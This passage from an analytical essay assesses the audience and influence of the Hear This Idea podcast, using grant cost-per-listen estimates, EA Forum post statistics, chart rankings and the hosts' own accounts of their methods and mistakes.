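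Trazzi then raised an objection to his own argument, that most of a new podcast's impact might come after its first ten episodes, when the grant is spent but the show continues. With 1,000 listeners per episode, a show that made 84 episodes, as Hear This Idea has, would reach 8.4 listens per dollar on a single $10,000 grant. That closes much of the gap, but it assumes the creators can carry on without further funding, and Hear This Idea received two more grants.

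He also suspected that a small show's core listeners would be more willing to change their minds, and would benefit more, than Fridman's average listener. In the middle case, each would have to benefit about eight times as much for the 84-episode show to match Fridman's. A difference that large seems unlikely for a general audience, but it may be plausible for the policymakers or new researchers whom Amplify's organisers had in mind.

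Finally, Trazzi questioned how much difference the money would make. Fridman was already interviewing people like MacAskill and Bostrom for free, and MacAskill had recently promoted a book on cable television. If nine in ten of the paid interviews would have happened anyway, the middle estimate for Fridman drops from 71 additional listens per dollar to seven, slightly below the estimate for the long-running small show. The same adjustment applies to small shows that would have gone ahead without a grant, and at least three of Amplify's eleven projects already existed.

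## What the hosts report about their audience and lessons

Michaël Trazzi's comparison of big and small podcasts depended on how many people hear each episode, but neither host of Hear This Idea appears to have published a download count, listener survey results or a breakdown of the show's spending. In his recent comments on the EA Forum, finm writes mostly about ethics and his research at Forethought, and the one recording he recommends is an interview with a colleague there. Between 2020 and 2022, though, the hosts said a fair amount about how they made the show and what they wanted to learn from listeners.

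### Asking forum readers for criticism

Moorhouse's first EA Forum post, in July 2020, was about the podcast. He estimated that about half of the episodes so far had some connection to effective altruism, and that each written article took about ten hours. At that rate, articles for all 20 numbered episodes of 2020 would have taken about 200 hours, not counting interviews or editing. For the episode with the co-director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, he tried to fit most of the movement's main arguments, terms and objections into fewer than 10,000 words.

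He asked for constructive criticism, apologised in case the post looked like self-promotion and invited readers to suggest guests, including themselves. Two readers replied, mostly with encouragement. One had already subscribed. The other offered to be interviewed and thought they would probably never have heard of the show without the post.

Six months later, in his round-up of the animal advocacy episodes, Moorhouse wrote that he and Righetti had found it surprisingly difficult to get constructive feedback. That post also received no comments. Each episode's page had one rating form for the audio and another for the article, and listeners could send an email, a forum message or an anonymous note.

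The energy and climate round-up of September 2021 got two comments, both friendly. One listener told finm that they had enjoyed all three interviews and now better understood what the Clean Air Task Force did. The other had started with the same episode and planned to try the ones about 80,000 Hours, Peter Singer and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. These choices suggest that the second listener was already interested in effective altruism.

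The hosts did better when they asked for questions instead of opinions. In *Suggest a question for Peter Singer*, from September 2020, Moorhouse said that if they got more than about five suggestions, he and Righetti would choose their favourites, giving some weight to other readers' votes and a bonus for originality. One reader wanted to know why Singer concentrated on poverty and near-term animal welfare. Another asked for the best arguments that welfare can be measured in amounts and not just ranked from worse to better. The post got only five comments, one of which was a link to the commenter's own interview with Singer, so the hosts can't have had much need to choose.

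Moorhouse and Righetti wrote 17 posts about the show between July 2020 and October 2021, counting those that the forum lists under the show's name. They asked for questions in six and presented finished interviews in the other eleven.

| Type of post | Number | Average points | Average comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for questions | 6 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Finished interviews | 11 | 16.8 | 0.9 |

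Some of the comments may be the hosts' own replies, and the request for questions to Christoph Winter of the Legal Priorities Project got no comments. The difference is still large, and it also appears for the two guests who had a post of each type. The request for questions to Jeffrey Sachs got 31 points and eight comments, while his interview got five points and no comments. The request for questions to Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours got 17 points and four comments, while his interview got six points and no comments.

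This doesn't show that the interviews disappointed anyone. Moorhouse posted the Sachs interview about two months after its release, as one of five posts in two weeks. Regular listeners may already have heard it, and other readers may have grown tired of the announcements. It also takes a minute to suggest a question and an hour or more to hear the answers. The highest score under the show's name, 48 points, was for an article by Moorhouse about asteroid risks, which people could judge without listening to an episode.

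After October 2021 the hosts stopped announcing episodes under that heading. Two guests, Michael Hinge and Joshua Monrad, later posted their own interviews, and in February 2024 forum user Vasco Grilo shared the interview about barriers to bioweapons. Nearly all the forum evidence therefore comes from before the podcast turned to AI, and it reveals little about who listened afterwards.

### Moorhouse's advice for new podcasters

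In *Advice for starting a podcast*, Moorhouse (2021) went through the steps in order, from arranging and conducting interviews to editing the audio, writing the accompanying article and promoting the result online. He also covered equipment, software and website design, shared tips from well-known podcasters and admitted some mistakes he and Righetti had made. He published the essay on 15 September, around the time of their first grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund and near the end of the period when they ran the show without outside funding.

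The hosts looked for guests at their own university and on the forum, and their first grant included money for an editor. Of the parts they gave figures for, the articles took the most work, and transcripts eventually replaced them.

The hosts also changed how they promoted the show. Moorhouse had shared no episodes on the forum since March 2021, but he began the run of five posts nine days after publishing the essay. He may have been following his own advice, or just had a backlog of interviews to share. Part of the new grant was for trying different kinds of advertising.

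This essay is good evidence of what making a podcast involves, since Moorhouse had done all the work himself, but it is weaker evidence of what makes a podcast succeed. Many people presumably edit carefully, write good notes and promote their episodes, but still give up after ten, and few of them publish advice. Finding out which habits matter would require comparing shows that lasted with shows that didn't.

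### The 50-episode retrospective

On 27 July 2022 Moorhouse and Righetti released a bonus episode about the show itself. Judging by the file size, it ran for nearly an hour and a half. They promised "all the highs, lows, and near-disasters along the way". Their topics included how the podcast began, why it existed, what they had learned about asking better questions, whether they should argue with guests more, and "Mistakes we've made (and are still making?)". They also discussed dream guests, future topics and ideas for the next 50 episodes. The published notes list these topics but not the hosts' answers.

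One item on the list was "a potential new program", almost certainly Amplify, which the hosts announced ten weeks later. They have been slower with the next 50 episodes and had released 34 of them by November 2025. It is unclear whether the AI series was already among the future topics in July 2022. The hosts announced it in February 2023 and began by rebroadcasting the article from 80,000 Hours, because they didn't think they could write a better introduction to the problem. They then made the series more or less as promised.

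There are some signs that the hosts took their own question about arguing with guests seriously. In the notes to episodes 42 to 50, just before the retrospective, two of the 37 topics are phrased as questions. In the notes to the eight episodes of 2024, 24 of 58 are, and several of those questions are objections. When Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw science funding at Open Philanthropy, came on to discuss research into neglected diseases, the hosts asked him, "Won't AI do all the R&D for us soon?" Moorhouse also argued, politely, with Joe Carlsmith about whether training could produce a schemer in small steps.

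The count is suggestive at best. All 24 questions come from four of the eight episodes, so the difference could reflect who wrote the notes. A host can also argue hard in an interview but summarise it blandly, or the reverse. A proper test would compare how often the hosts challenged answers in transcripts from before and after July 2022.

The notes contain several small, uncorrected mistakes. The introductions to the interviews with Trefethen and Tamay Besiroglu both include a sentence about the risks and benefits of open-source AI models. The hosts evidently copied it from the notes to the previous episode, with Elizabeth Seger, which was actually about that subject. Several links in the notes to Carlsmith's interview don't work for listeners because they point to "localhost", an address that works only on the computer where someone is building the website.

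These slips don't affect the interviews. The hosts were more careful about substance. They told listeners that Seger had referred to an old draft of the official definition of open-source AI and that the current draft was much better. They also said they had recorded the conversation before Meta released its Llama 3.1 models.

The hosts invited listeners to leave a tip until June 2022. From episode 50 that summer, they instead offered a free book to anyone who filled in their feedback form. The offer disappeared from the show notes after August 2023 but remains on the website, where Hear This Idea estimates that the form takes five to 15 minutes and says that answers can be anonymous.

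Offering books in exchange for feedback makes sense for hosts who had struggled to get it otherwise. The offer probably prompts responses from people who wouldn't otherwise bother, including some with complaints. It can't reach people who gave up on the show after one episode and never saw it, and they may have the most useful criticism. The hosts don't seem to have published what they learned from the form, or how many books they gave away.

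### Charts, ratings and favourite episodes

The closest thing to a public audience figure is the show's ranking in Apple's podcast charts. My Podcast Data, which tracks these charts, lists the show in the social sciences charts for France and the UK in the summer of 2025. It also lists several more chart appearances in April and May 2026.

| Country | Dates | Place on each day |
|---|---|---|
| France | 29 July to 3 August 2025 | 41, 49, 68, 74, 84, 98 |
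| UK | 29 July to 1 August 2025 | 69, 79, 90, 97 |
| UK | 25 to 28 April 2026 | 31, 59, 77, 99 |
| UK | 15 and 16 May 2026 | 69, 79 |
| US | 15 May 2026 | 90 |
| UK | 20 to 22 May 2026 | 50, 78, 90 |

The service displays ten rankings at a time, so the podcast may have ranked higher on other dates, such as when it was releasing an episode every three weeks. The service lists no recent Spotify rankings for the podcast.

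None of these appearances came soon after a new episode. The 2025 ones came in the middle of the hiatus, and the 2026 ones came more than five months after the interview with Dean Spears. In every run longer than a day, the show entered at its highest position and fell each day until it left the chart. This pattern fits a brief burst of interest, perhaps from a recommendation, better than it fits a steady audience.

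So people were still finding the podcast in 2026, but the charts don't show how many. A chart position only ranks a show against others in the same category and country on the same day. Ranking 31st in the UK could mean fewer listeners than ranking 90th in the US, which has far more potential listeners. A show may also need only a small number of new listeners to enter a category chart.

Ratings would have a different weakness. The hosts call an honest rating the best way to support the show, so listeners may leave one as much to help the hosts as to judge the work. Forum points are also biased, because the EA Forum gives more weight to the votes of established users. A high score means that committed members of the movement liked a post, whether or not they played the episode.

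Goodpods, a podcast app, ranks Moorhouse and Righetti's episodes by its users' listens and likes, and their interview with Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on bioweapons is first. Grilo chose the same episode to share on the forum, so it may well be a favourite. But Goodpods' users are only some of the show's listeners, and the ranking doesn't include totals, so it could reflect only a handful of them.

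### From listeners to influence

Even a full set of download figures would leave the main question open. Suppose the hosts want to persuade people to move into more useful careers. The number of moves that the podcast causes is

N × (p₁ − p₀),

where N is the number of listeners, p₁ is the share of them who change careers, and p₀ is the share who would have done so without the show. Downloads and chart places bear only on N. A survey of listeners can help with p₁, but p₀ is much harder to find out.

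For example, if 30 listeners changed careers and 20 of them would have done so anyway, the podcast would have caused ten changes. A survey that only counted career changes among listeners would give a figure of 30. This error is likely to be serious for Hear This Idea because its hosts advertised it on the EA Forum, where many people are already thinking about their careers and hear the same ideas from friends, events and other podcasts.

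Recruitment to a movement, which Amplify's organisers considered perhaps the greatest effect of such podcasts, is easier to study. Researchers can ask people who have joined what first drew them in. Unlike chart places and forum points, this method starts with a known outcome and looks for its cause. But people's memories are imperfect, and someone who names a podcast may have heard about it from a friend who would otherwise have interested them in another way. No comparable survey is public for Hear This Idea. Even a count of the people who applied for careers advice through the link in Habiba Islam's episode would have included some who were going to apply anyway.

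The hosts' own accounts are limited because Moorhouse and Righetti chose what to include, including which mistakes to mention, and because most of the listeners who replied in public already liked the show. The hosts do seem candid, though, and they titled one topic "Mistakes we've made".

It would also be hard to tell which of the hosts' habits worked. In just over a year from the summer of 2021, they received their first grant, got money for an editor, tried advertising, ran a series of interviews on biosecurity and began offering books in exchange for feedback. If the audience grew over that time, any of these could be the reason, as could the growing public interest in effective altruism that year.

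The articles would have been the easiest thing to test. The hosts could have written one for every other episode and compared how many people visited the page, played the interview and left a rating. Each article took ten hours of work, so even a rough answer would have been useful, but neither host has reported trying this.
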